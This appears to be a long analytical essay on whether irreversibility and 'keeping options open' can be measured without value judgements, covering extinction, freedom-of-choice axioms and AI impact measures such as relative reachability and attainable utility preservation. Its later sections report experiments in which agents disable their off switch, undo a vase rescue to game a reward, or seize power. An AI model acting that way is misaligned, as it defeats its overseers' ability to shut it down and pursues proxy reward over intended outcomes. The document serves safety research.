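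Applying the phrase "has reason to" requires a judgement about which attachments are reasonable. An interviewer could avoid that judgement by asking the smallholders what they actually consider irreplaceable, and wouldn't need to share their attachments to do so. The result would be a purely factual report of the form "irreversible for these people, given what they value". But a rule needs more than such reports, because the investor can supply one too, and someone has to decide whose counts.

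Time limits raise similar problems. Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its Fifth Assessment Report called a changed state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change. This compares two measurable periods, so it is nearly neutral, but it gives odd results. A forest that burned in a week and regrew in a century would seem to count as irreversibly changed, while one that declined over a thousand years and recovered over another thousand would not. The Sixth Assessment Report instead compares the recovery with "the time scale of interest", which fits ordinary usage better but leaves open whose interest sets the time scale. Both definitions cover only natural recovery, so the valley town's ability to open its sluices is irrelevant to both.

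Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political" time horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. An ice sheet that took 3,000 years to regrow would be irreversibly lost on the political horizon, but perhaps not on the 10,000-year one. Buhr and colleagues, who also discuss these studies, think the choice of horizon should be open to democratic deliberation. *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice* (2025) leaves open how far into the future our duties extend. More precise climate models would not settle either question.

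Politicians also have reasons to set the limit where it suits them. Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout irreversible but experts disagree* (2026) reports that Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, called the country's exit from nuclear power irreversible, although his party had campaigned before the 2025 election on plans to reactivate some of the closed plants. His coalition partner, the Social Democratic Party, refused to reactivate them. Parliament had enough votes to lift the legal ban with the help of the right-wing Alternative for Germany, but Merz had ruled out working with that party. Whatever the state of the reactors, part of the obstacle was this political choice, and a chancellor with different priorities might have called the same exit reversible.

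### Extinction

Extinction is the case where irreversibility is most likely to be definable without value judgements. Buhr and colleagues distinguish relative irreversibility, which depends on a chosen scale, from categorical irreversibility, where no return is possible. Extinction is their standard example of the categorical kind. People who disagree about oak plantations and artificial rivers mostly agree that the dodo is extinct.

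Even so, whether a lost species counts as replaced can depend on the grouping used. Pols and Romijn imagine another large herbivore taking over the role of the Javan rhinoceros. An ecologist who grouped forests by how much vegetation animals ate would then find that the forest had recovered, while someone who valued the rhinoceros itself would not. Buhr and colleagues also mention "de-extinction" technologies, whose promoters claim they can bring species back. If these worked, whether an extinction was permanent would depend partly on whether anyone cared enough to pay to reverse it.

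Human extinction is a stronger case because it makes most of the disputed choices irrelevant. If no humans are left, there is no need to agree on a price ceiling or on which people must be able to reverse the change. The answer is the same over a political horizon as over an ethical one. The exceptions are remote, such as a later civilisation growing humans from preserved DNA. Under the grouping "humans exist", extinction looks as close to irreversible as anything a policy could address.

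But "humans exist" is still one way of grouping states. Someone who cares whether Earth has a technological civilisation, but not which species builds it, would group them differently. The Forethought essay estimates that another species would probably build one eventually if most other mammals survived, which would reverse the change. Most people would find this grouping perverse, and perhaps they are right, but their objection that it leaves out something important is a value judgement.

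Agreement among groupings can identify a neutral set of irreversible changes only if somebody first excludes the unreasonable groupings. Otherwise, no change is irreversible under every grouping, because nothing is irreversible when all states are in one group.IF a change counts as irreversible when *any* grouping makes it so, the finest grouping forbids everything, as it would for Armstrong's robot. The least contentious way to exclude groupings is probably to consider only those that people actually use, which a survey could establish. Human extinction would very likely count as irreversible under all of them. So might the death of a language that nobody had recorded, or the burning of the only copy of a book.

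A core of this kind would be useful, since preventing human extinction matters, but it would leave out most of what people fear from lock-in. A permanent tyranny might destroy nothing that its subjects couldn't rebuild. It would end within a day if all its officials stopped obeying, and it lasts only because they won't. The core would also include some losses that people want. Health workers have spent decades trying to eradicate the Guinea worm, a painful human parasite, and if they succeed the worm will be extinct. In other cases, every choice is irreversible. Pols and Romijn imagine that the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and that the only way to save the antelopes is to kill the tigers. A species will disappear either way, so a rule against irreversible loss gives no reason to prefer either choice.

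## Can open options be counted without deciding which matter?

When every choice closes something off, as with the tigers and the antelopes, people could still follow a rule of choosing whatever leaves the most options open. An option is a future state or course of action that people can still reach. Counting options seems to require no view about which of them are good, and AI researchers have written formulas that reward a machine for keeping many states within reach. Economists had already studied counting as a way to measure freedom of choice, and one of their theorems shows which assumptions simple counting requires.

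### The train and the two buses

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, where a menu is a set of options from which somebody will pick one. They proposed three axioms:

- **No choice.** All menus with a single option offer equal freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
- **Some choice.** A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
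- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change how they rank against each other.

The ranking must also be consistent, so that if menu A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. Only one ranking satisfies all of this, and it ranks menus by their number of options. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives a proof, which is easy to follow with a traveller who might have a train, a red bus and a blue bus:

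1. A traveller who has only the train and one who has only the blue bus are equally free, by the no-choice axiom.
2. Give both of them the red bus as well. By independence they are still equally free, so a train and a bus offer exactly as much freedom as two buses of different colours.
3. Swapping options one at a time like this can turn any menu into any other menu of the same size, so all menus of the same size tie.
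4. Two buses offer more freedom than one, by the some-choice axiom. Add the train to both menus, and all three vehicles offer more freedom than the train and one bus. In the same way, an extra option always adds freedom.
5. To compare menus of different sizes, remove options from the larger one until the sizes match. The trimmed menu ties with the smaller one, and the full menu beats the trimmed one, so the larger menu wins.

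Pattanaik and Xu themselves called simple counting a "naive principle". Most people would say that a train and a bus offer more choice than two buses that differ only in colour, but counting ranks the two pairs equally, so at least one of its axioms must be wrong.

Foster blames the no-choice axiom and weakens the other two to see what changes. If he requires only that an extra option never reduce freedom, the axioms allow just one more ranking, in which all menus tie. If he also limits independence to adding options, not removing them, the axioms allow rules that count options up to a cap. With a cap of two, a society with two possible futures ranks as equally free as one with two thousand. None of these rules depends on what the options are.

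Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, draw a different conclusion from a similar example with cars. We can accept that a traveller who must take the train is as free as one who must drive a blue car, yet deny that they remain equally free once both can also drive a red car, because the red car adds more to the train than to the blue car. This is an objection to the part of independence about adding options, which Foster considers uncontroversial. The objection seems good, since the problem with the buses appears only when the second vehicle is added.

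### Great, terrific and wonderful

The economist Amartya Sen objected that nobody can rank freedom without considering how good the options are. Foster illustrates the objection with two menus. One contains a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option, and the other a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. Counting options ranks the two menus as offering equal freedom. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* describes the contrary intuition that how free a person is depends on the value of the available alternatives. Sen's work led to many rankings that measure this value by the person's own preferences.

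A supporter of counting could reply that treating all options alike avoids judging them. Foster's discussion suggests that this reply works if we know nothing about the options except that they differ, because counting is then close to the best we can do. If we know what people think of the options, the supporter has to explain why we should ignore it. The valley town's council knows a good deal about what residents think of farms and floods. It could count "flooded to ten metres" and "flooded to eleven metres" as two options and "farmed" as one, without using any evaluative word, but then the rule would treat an extra metre of water as mattering as much as the farms.

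### Traffic lights and churches

Political philosophers have had a parallel dispute about liberty. In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), Charles Taylor argued that we can't say how free a society is without judging which freedoms are significant. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but presumably had far fewer traffic lights. Only a minority of Londoners practised a religion in public, but nearly all of them had to stop at red lights, so traffic lights in Britain might have blocked more individual acts than the ban on religion did in Albania. Taylor thought it absurd to conclude that Albania was the freer country, because religious freedom matters more, given the place religion has in people's lives.

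Ian Carter disagreed in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argued that freedom has value apart from the value of the particular things people are free to do, and he called this its non-specific value. One reason is that nobody knows which options will turn out to be useful, so people have a reason to want more of them, whatever they are. A measure that weighted each option by its present worth would leave this reason out. The council could give almost the same argument for leaving the valley's future open, so a value-free measure of freedom would suit an anti-lock-in rule very well.

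Such a measure needs a rule for what counts as one option. A woman walking to church is also taking exercise and annoying her atheist neighbour, and one could divide her walk into a thousand smaller walks. Carter treats an action as a physical event at a particular place and time, so describing the walk differently doesn't add a second action. He also divides space and time into equal units, so nobody can increase the total by dividing the walk more finely. A person's freedom is then, roughly, the share of all conceivable combinations of actions that nobody prevents that person from performing.

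This deals with the buses. If the red and the blue bus take the same road at the same hour, the passenger makes almost the same movement in either, while the train goes somewhere else. It may also deal with the comparison between Britain and Albania. A red light delays a driver for a minute, but a state that bans worship and stops its citizens from leaving blocks a great deal of movement for years. A purely physical measure could therefore rank Britain as freer without any judgement that religion matters.

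The physical measure works less well for small but important movements. Calling the president a murderer takes a few seconds and moves very little matter. A law against saying so prevents less motion than a law against driving on beaches, and a tyranny that let people travel anywhere but forbade them to say a few dozen sentences might score quite well. Carter could answer that a regime has to block many other actions to enforce such a ban. That has usually been true, but it would be less true of a regime with cheap and thorough surveillance, the kind that people worried about lock-in have in mind.

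*Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* raises a more general difficulty. Both sides accept that, other things being equal, a more diverse set of freedoms offers more freedom overall. But its diversity seems to depend on whether its members differ significantly, and significance seems to be a matter of value. Carter denies that this defeats a value-free measure. *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation* defends a compromise in which a person's freedom depends partly on the value of particular freedoms and partly on their physical features. Anyone adopting it would still have to decide how to weigh physical extent against value.

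### A hundred and three futures

Suppose a society has 103 possible futures. In 100 of them it is a tyranny, and these differ only in details such as who rules and what the police wear. In the other three it is a democracy. A policy that closed off the democracies would leave 100 options open, while one that closed off the tyrannies would leave three. A society that had to choose between these policies and followed the rule "keep as many options open as possible" would give up democracy.

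The obvious repair is to count kinds of future instead of variants. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, discuss a rule that does this. It sorts options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and counts the smallest number of groups needed. There are then two options, and closing either kind leaves 50 per cent. But other groupings are possible:

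| What the rule counts | Options now | Left if the democracies close | Left if the tyrannies close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every variant | 103 | 100 (97%) | 3 (3%) |
| Tyranny or democracy | 2 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| Each democracy separately, all tyrannies as one | 4 | 1 (25%) | 3 (75%) |
| Whether people settle other planets | 2 | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) |

Someone who expects to be a subject no matter who rules might favour the grouping that counts all tyrannies as one option. Under the last grouping, closing off either kind of government removes no options, assuming that each kind settles other planets in some of its futures and not in others.

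The number of variants depends on who wrote the list. If a political scientist distinguished fifty electoral systems for each of the three democracies, there would be 150 democratic futures and 100 tyrannies. Closing the democracies would then leave 40 per cent of the options rather than 97 per cent, although nothing about the society would have changed. As before, the problem is coarse-graining, and here it changes which policy the rule recommends.

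Bossert and colleagues suggest using objective judgement or social norms, not individual opinion, to decide which options are similar. For example, political parties could be compared on "several important issues" such as tax, education and defence. The word "important" also appeared in the definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in*, and it is no easier to remove here. A voter who cared only about the treatment of farm animals might find a country's socialists and conservatives indistinguishable. Which social norms prevail is at least a factual question, but under a tyranny this approach could mean using the tyranny's norms to decide which options are similar.

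One might instead treat similarity as a matter of degree. Bervoets and Gravel assume only that we can compare differences, for example by saying that a chimpanzee and a bee are less alike than a trout and a salmon. From three axioms they derive a rule that ranks a set by its two most dissimilar members and ignores the rest. In their example, walking and taking the train are the least alike of four ways to travel, so a traveller with only those two has as diverse a set of options as one who also has a bicycle and a car. They concede that this is counterintuitive. Under this rule, the society would lose no diversity if it kept only the harshest tyranny and the freest democracy and closed the other 101 futures, assuming those two are the least alike.

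### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem, which seems to rule out any neutral way of grouping futures. It implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Suppose there are only three futures, tyrannies A and B and democracy C, and a property is defined by which of them have it. There are then eight properties, because each future can either have a given property or lack it (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). A and B share two of these, the one that only they have ("is a tyranny") and the one that all three have. A and C also share two, the one that only they have ("is either tyranny A or a democracy") and the one that all three have. The property that only A and C have may sound contrived, but it matters as much as "is a tyranny" if every property counts equally.

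More generally, for n things there are 2ⁿ properties, and any two of the things share 2ⁿ⁻² of those properties. Any two of the 103 futures therefore share 2¹⁰¹ properties, whether they are two tyrannies or a tyranny and a democracy. To say that the two tyrannies are more alike, one has to give some properties more weight than others.

The theorem shows that somebody must select or weight properties in order to group futures. It doesn't show that they must do so by what they approve of, so it doesn't prove that grouping futures requires a value judgement. Biologists group swans by ancestry without preferring swans to ducks, and physicists group states of a gas by temperature. A political scientist might likewise group futures by whether the courts are independent, if that predicted much else about those futures. "Tyranny" and "democracy" could then be characterising terms in Nagel's sense.

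It is harder to decide which classification an anti-lock-in rule should use. Whether people settle other planets might predict as much about a future as its form of government does, but about different things, such as energy use and population. Predictive power alone would then give no reason to choose between the two classifications. The natural reason to choose form of government is that people fear permanent tyranny more than staying on Earth. Someone could define a rule in purely factual terms using either classification, but to recommend one over the other, they would have to say why its distinctions matter.

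### A child's open future

Philosophers of childhood have argued about keeping options open for decades. In 1980 Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a right to an open future. A small child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but parents can violate the child's right to choose one later by closing off the choice now. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, describes Feinberg's test case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. In that case, an American court let Amish parents, members of a traditional Christian farming community, take their children out of school after the eighth grade and train them in farming and crafts.

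Claudia Mills replied that no upbringing keeps every option open. A child usually has to start young to have a real chance of becoming a concert violinist, and the hours spent practising are not available for gymnastics. Trying a little of everything makes both careers less likely. Parents cannot avoid closing off options by doing nothing, since a child nobody teaches to read has even fewer.

The Amish case has the same structure as the 103 futures. More schooling would prepare a teenager for hundreds of jobs, but it might make it harder to feel at home in an Amish village. If we count occupations, more schooling clearly leaves more options open. If we count ways of life, with "Amish" and "modern American" as the two options, each upbringing favours one. Feinberg thought parents should keep open the options that fit the child's own natural tendencies, which gives a way to choose between the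 counts. That makes the task manageable, but it assumes that a good life for a child is one that develops those tendencies.

*Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006) reports that people have invoked this right against cloning, genetic selection and genetic engineering, while disagreeing about how these would close a child's future. *No right to an open future* (2025) argues that the justified claims made in the right's name already follow from the child's interests or other uncontroversial rights, and that talk of openness obscures the considerations that matter. The same objection might apply to a rule against lock-in. If everyone who wants to "keep options open" means the options of living in freedom and safety, it would be clearer to say so, though they would then no longer appear neutral.

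### Whose possible wants?

A more promising approach is to weight options by what people might come to want. The rule's author then doesn't have to judge the options. The hundred tyrannies also lose their advantage, because a new variant adds nothing unless somebody might prefer it to what is already available.

Foster shows how this works, starting with a list of all the preferences a person might turn out to have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if, for each of those preferences, its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best. In his example, a film fan called Kamala is sometimes in the mood for dancing and sometimes for fights. Four films range from nearly all dancing to nearly all fighting, and she ranks them in opposite orders in her two moods. We can still tell, without counting the films or judging which are good, that a choice between the two extreme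 films offers more freedom than a choice between the two in the middle, because it gives her the best film in either mood.

The ranking depends on the list of moods. If Kamala might also want a balance of dancing and fights, the middle films would sometimes be best and the method could no longer rank the two menus. Someone therefore has to decide which possible wants go on the list. Foster shows that the seemingly neutral choice, admitting every logically possible preference, removes the gain. The method can then establish only that a menu offers at least as much freedom as any menu it wholly contains, because somebody might prefer any option, even tyranny number 47, to all the others. If we break the remaining ties by his method of counting, we are back to Pattanaik and Xu.

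A shorter list of wants needs a reason for leaving some out. Bervoets and Gravel describe a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu that considers only the preferences a reasonable person can have. Gustafsson's *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* similarly connects the value of a choice to whether rational people may differ about the best option. If no reasonable person would prefer any of the tyrannies, closing off all hundred of them takes away no freedom, which is the answer most people want. But the rule then uses "reasonable" to exclude the tyrannies, just as an openly evaluative rule would use "good".

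Forecasting what people will want might avoid this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed attaching a probability to each preference a person might have, and valuing a menu by how well the person can expect to do from it. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that later generations will love liberty and a 10 per cent chance that they will love order. A future scores 1 if people get the kind of government they want and 0 if they don't. Leaving both democracies and tyrannies open is then worth 1, closing off the tyrannies leaves 0.9, and closing off the democracies leaves 0.1. Adding another thousand tyrannies to the list would not change these figures.

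Choosing the scores still requires a judgement about how to compare one person's disappointment with another's. If lovers of order would suffer ten times as much in a democracy as lovers of liberty would in a tyranny, the two closures would lose almost the same amount of value. The probabilities are factual, but the policy under assessment can change them. Rulers who closed off democracy would probably also run the schools, and might raise a generation in which 90 per cent loved order. Measured by what that generation wants, closing the democracies would have left 0.9 of the value instead of 0.1. Excluding wants that the rulers had instilled would again require a judgement about which ways of acquiring wants are legitimate.

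## What happened when AI researchers tried to write value-free rules?

Arrow's method requires a forecast of what people will want, which some AI researchers hoped to do without. They were training agents by reward, and such an agent learns whatever earns the reward, even if its designers would hate the result. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that must carry a box across a room. If its reward depends only on the box, it has no reason to walk around a vase in its path, and designers can't list in advance everything it should leave alone.

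One remedy is to teach the agent what people value, but the teaching might fail, and any safeguard that relied on it would fail too. Impact measures promised protection that didn't depend on the teaching. Under an impact measure, the agent's reward at each step becomes

task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline),

where β sets how heavily changes count. With a suitable β, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette earns a large reward, but it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

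### A vase on a small grid

A robot has to get from the start to the goal on this grid:

| Start | Vase | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| floor | floor | floor |

The robot can cross the top row in two steps and break the vase, or go around it along the bottom row in four. A state is a full description of the grid, here the robot's position and whether the vase is whole. There are 11 states, because the robot can be on any of five squares while the vase is whole and on any of six once it is broken.

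Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state:

d = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0).

The sum runs over every state s, and R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count.

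While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 11 states. After breaking it, the robot can reach only six, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. Going round incurs no penalty, since the robot can always walk back. If the robot loses one point per step, the shortcut saves two points. If the penalty applies only once, the robot will therefore go round whenever the penalty's weight, β, is above 4.4.

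That threshold depends on how the designers describe the grid. Suppose they also record which of ten arrangements the shards are in, and the robot can kick the shards from any arrangement into any other. There are now 65 states, and breaking the vase still removes only five of them. The penalty falls to 1/13, so β must be above 26 to save the vase.

Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, each of which awards points for certain states. The penalty for an action is the summed change in how well the agent could pursue them:

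penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|.

Qᵢ is the most points the agent could collect for goal i from now on, with later points counting for less. The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale. The weight λ has the same role as β, and the scale is usually the total points the agent could collect on all the goals after doing nothing for a moment.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth a point per step while it is satisfied, and a point loses 10 per cent of its value for every step of delay. A point at every step for ever is then worth 10. From the start square, the robot's prospects are:

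| Auxiliary goal | If it waits | If it steps onto the vase | If it steps onto the detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vase is whole | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| The robot is at the start | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| The robot is at the goal | 7.3 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| Total change from waiting | – | 10.7 | 1.6 |

Breaking the vase carries a far larger penalty than starting the detour, but mostly because "the vase is whole" is on the list of goals, and whoever put it there already knew that vases matter. Turner and colleagues therefore had a computer generate the goals by giving every state a random score between 0 and 1.

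### Compared with what?

Both formulas need a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues compare three. The simplest is the starting state, but the world changes even when the agent does nothing. In their example, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent whose penalty is measured against that state takes the sushi off the belt, a behaviour called clinginess.

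The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase survives. It can end the penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

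Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. This baseline can miss delayed effects, since a vase placed on a belt stays whole for a few more steps. The usual fix is to simulate the agent doing nothing from then on, both after the action and after a step of inaction, and compare the results.

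Stepwise inaction also needs a sensible definition of doing nothing. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but admit that such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

Turner and colleagues note that each baseline depends on an assumption about how the world comes to suit the correct goal. The starting state is a good standard if the world already suited that goal when the agent arrived, and inaction is if the world would have come to suit it without the agent. Nobody can check either assumption without some idea of what the correct goal is.

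### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures on agents that learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the behaviour the designers wanted, and 0 meant the behaviour they feared. In the box environment, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner for good, while a longer route pushes it aside. The results for relative reachability, in the version that discounts states further away, were:

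| Environment | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | good | 0 | good |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

The sushi and vase environments mainly tested whether a penalty would cause new problems, and an agent with no penalty already did well in both. Only the box environment had much for a penalty to prevent. A cruder measure, based only on how hard it was to return to the baseline, failed there because moving the box in either direction made an exact return impossible, so both routes received the maximum penalty.

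Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small worlds, with 30 random auxiliary goals in each trial. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. AUP with the stepwise baseline passed all five tests. An ordinary learning agent failed the first three, and relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests.

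The off-switch test shows why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to be shut down can pursue hardly any goals, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A measure that counted only losses would not discourage the agent from doing this. However, penalising gains also means penalising improvements that people would welcome.

The random goals contained no specific information about crates or people, yet five of them were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that being able to pursue one goal often goes with being able to pursue others. If so, designers could preserve the ability to pursue the right goal without knowing what that goal is.

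### A single goal in SafeLife

These worlds had at most a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells come to life, survive or die depending on how many neighbours are alive. An agent walks through the grid creating and destroying cells, and the grid has billions of possible states. Wainwright and Eckersley meant the test to measure progress on side effects, which they called a large and unsolved problem.

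In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) scaled AUP up to SafeLife. The agent earned reward for making grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green cells did not affect this reward, but the researchers counted disturbance to green patterns as the side effect.

They used only one auxiliary goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number. That number, whatever it represented, became the goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, and only then trained on its real task with the penalty. The same learning algorithm without a penalty served as the comparison:

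| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make grey cells | 28% | higher |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Make grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

This is the strongest evidence that a rule might need very little information about values. Nobody told the agent that green patterns mattered, but in the third task it disturbed less than half as many of them and earned more reward.

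When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random formula, side effects fell by 48 per cent in the third task but hardly at all in the others. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers, who couldn't explain why. In the three tasks without random cells, a crude penalty for every changed cell limited side effects about as well as AUP or better, although the agent usually earned less reward. Where yellow cells kept appearing, the agent wandered about under this penalty and usually earned nothing.

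### What the designers had already supplied

The agents learned nothing directly about human values, but in both studies someone who knew what counted as a good result helped set the strength of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths (β), from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent, which they describe as the designer's true preferences. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tuned their settings on one SafeLife task before using them on all four.

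The designers also made value judgements when they chose what each world would record. A state in the crate world records where the agent and the crate are, but not dust or air currents, so every random goal is about those positions. On the vase grid, which has 11 states, a random goal has a 5 in 11 chance of giving its highest score to a state with a whole vase, so five random goals have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does. If the designers also record which of ten arrangements the shards are in, the chance for five goals falls to 33 per cent. A few random goals work well when the designers have already left out most of what doesn't matter.

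Krakovna later named this as her main concern about impact measures. In the real world, she expected random goals to depend mostly on things like the positions of air molecules. An agent that couldn't perceive molecules would group states more as people do, but things people can't easily perceive can matter a great deal to them, such as poisonous gas in a room. In an earlier paper, she, Orseau and colleagues had suggested giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

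Turner answered that AUP, as he meant it for the real world, compares what the agent can bring about in its own future observations rather than comparing states. He suspected that random goals worked because nearly every goal requires power, so the content of the goals would hardly matter. An agent that seized control of a factory, for example, would become better at almost anything it might pursue.

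This seems plausible for large seizures of power, and it might explain why a single arbitrary goal worked so well in SafeLife. It helps less with the water in Armstrong's bucket. It also concerns the agent's power, while an anti-lock-in rule has to protect people's ability to change things, which they can lose even if the agent gains no power.

### Objective, safe and useful

In the debate over Turner's 2018 proposal, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that any impact measure could easily meet all three of its supporters' requirements at once. The measure should be objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values. It should be safe, meaning that it prevents every catastrophic plan. And it should leave the AI able to do useful things.

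It is easy to write a rule that meets any two of the three goals of objectivity, safety and usefulness. Heavily penalizing every action is objective and safe, but the agent never does anything. Having no penalty is objective and leaves the agent useful, but it isn't safe. Perfect knowledge of human values would presumably make an agent safe and useful, but a rule based on that knowledge wouldn't be objective.

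Shah expected a conflict because impact and value are different things. He gave the example of asking an AI to design a robot to care for elderly people. He tentatively claimed that AUP would either block the design or, if it allowed such work, also allow some catastrophic plan. A good design for a care robot might, for instance, teach people enough to build a dangerous AI.

Turner thought that human approval might help. In his 2018 version, the agent expects that people are more likely to switch it off if they dislike what it does. Being switched off would greatly reduce its abilities, so actions that people dislike carry a higher penalty. Shah replied that the more the method relied on approval, the less objective it became. He added that approval would not always be enough: if an asteroid were about to wipe out humanity, the agent might be unable to act even if it knew that people wanted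 it to.

The formula itself is value-neutral, and Turner pointed out that the agent needs no learned model of human values. But approval seems to make the rule depend on values in practice, because the agent's behaviour depends on the values of whoever can reach the switch.

Turner also objected that Shah's claim about every possible impact measure was very strong, and that it is often hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it". He had worked on the proposal alone for two months and doubted he had spent more than five minutes making it less restrictive. He thought several problems that had once looked impossible had already been solved. Shah agreed that he hadn't proved his claim, and restated it as a demand that anyone proposing a measure explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. Turner's caution about such broad claims is equally a reason to doubt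 his own remark about "any approach" to avoiding lock-in.

Krakovna nearly agreed with Shah. She thought that irrelevant details might be so hard to filter out that no measure could be both useful and truly independent of values. But she didn't consider independence very important in itself, and proposed asking instead whether designing an impact measure is easier than teaching an AI human values in general. She cited a method that learns what to leave alone from the state in which the agent finds the world. For example, if a vase is still unbroken in a room full of people, they have presumably been taking care not to knock it over.

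*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) fits her standard. It builds on AUP but adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent runs, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone has to specify which outcomes are undesirable, but they don't need a complete theory of what is good.

Krakovna's test suits engineers better than it suits people writing a rule against lock-in. Engineers can be satisfied if a small amount of information about values is enough, but a rule meant to win support from people who disagree about the future also needs that information to be uncontroversial. Few people would object to a designer who ranked vases above air molecules, but many would object to one who ranked democracies above theocracies, though the second ranking might take no more information.

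### Helping every goal equally

Evan Hubinger, also an AI safety researcher, doubted that adding an impact penalty to an AI's training would do much good, because the measure of impact would have to capture basically everything people care about. He wanted to use the mathematics instead to test whether an optimisation procedure favours some goals over others. An AI might be much better at advancing goals that are easy to specify, such as profit, than ones that are hard to specify, such as a good childhood. It would then shift the future towards the easily specified goals, even if it obeyed everyone.

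His test gives the procedure each goal in turn and records how much more of that goal it achieves than doing nothing would. The test then takes the standard deviation of these gains. If a procedure raises profit by 10 and the cleanliness of rivers by 10, in comparable units, the standard deviation is 0 and the procedure is neutral. If it raises profit by 18 and cleanliness by 2, the standard deviation is 8. The average gain is 10 in both cases, so a measure based on the average wouldn't distinguish the two procedures.

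This comes closer to neutrality of effect than AUP does, but putting profit and clean rivers into comparable units requires a judgement about how much of one matches how much of the other. The result also depends on which goals are listed. A commenter pointed out that nobody can make more perpetual motion machines. If that goal is on the list alongside paperclips, even a perfectly fair procedure will look biased. Hubinger hoped that later work would remove the need for a set containing all the values people care about.

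He also explained that if help is equal, giving the procedure to people with different goals shouldn't change their shares of resources. Someone who thinks the present shares are unjust would not consider that result neutral.

### Measuring what a person can do

Shah noticed that penalising every change in what people can achieve would stop an AI from helping them. Researchers on "empowerment" instead reward an AI for increasing a person's control over what happens. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the channel capacity between a person's actions and the resulting states, which is roughly how much the person can determine the future by choosing what to do. A person who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A person with eight buttons that all ring the same bell has zero bits, because the choice of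 button doesn't change the outcome.

The measure does not depend on what the outcomes are, so it is neutral in content but can miss losses. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent destroyed the sushi and put a vase in its place, empowerment might not change, because one set of reachable states would have replaced another.

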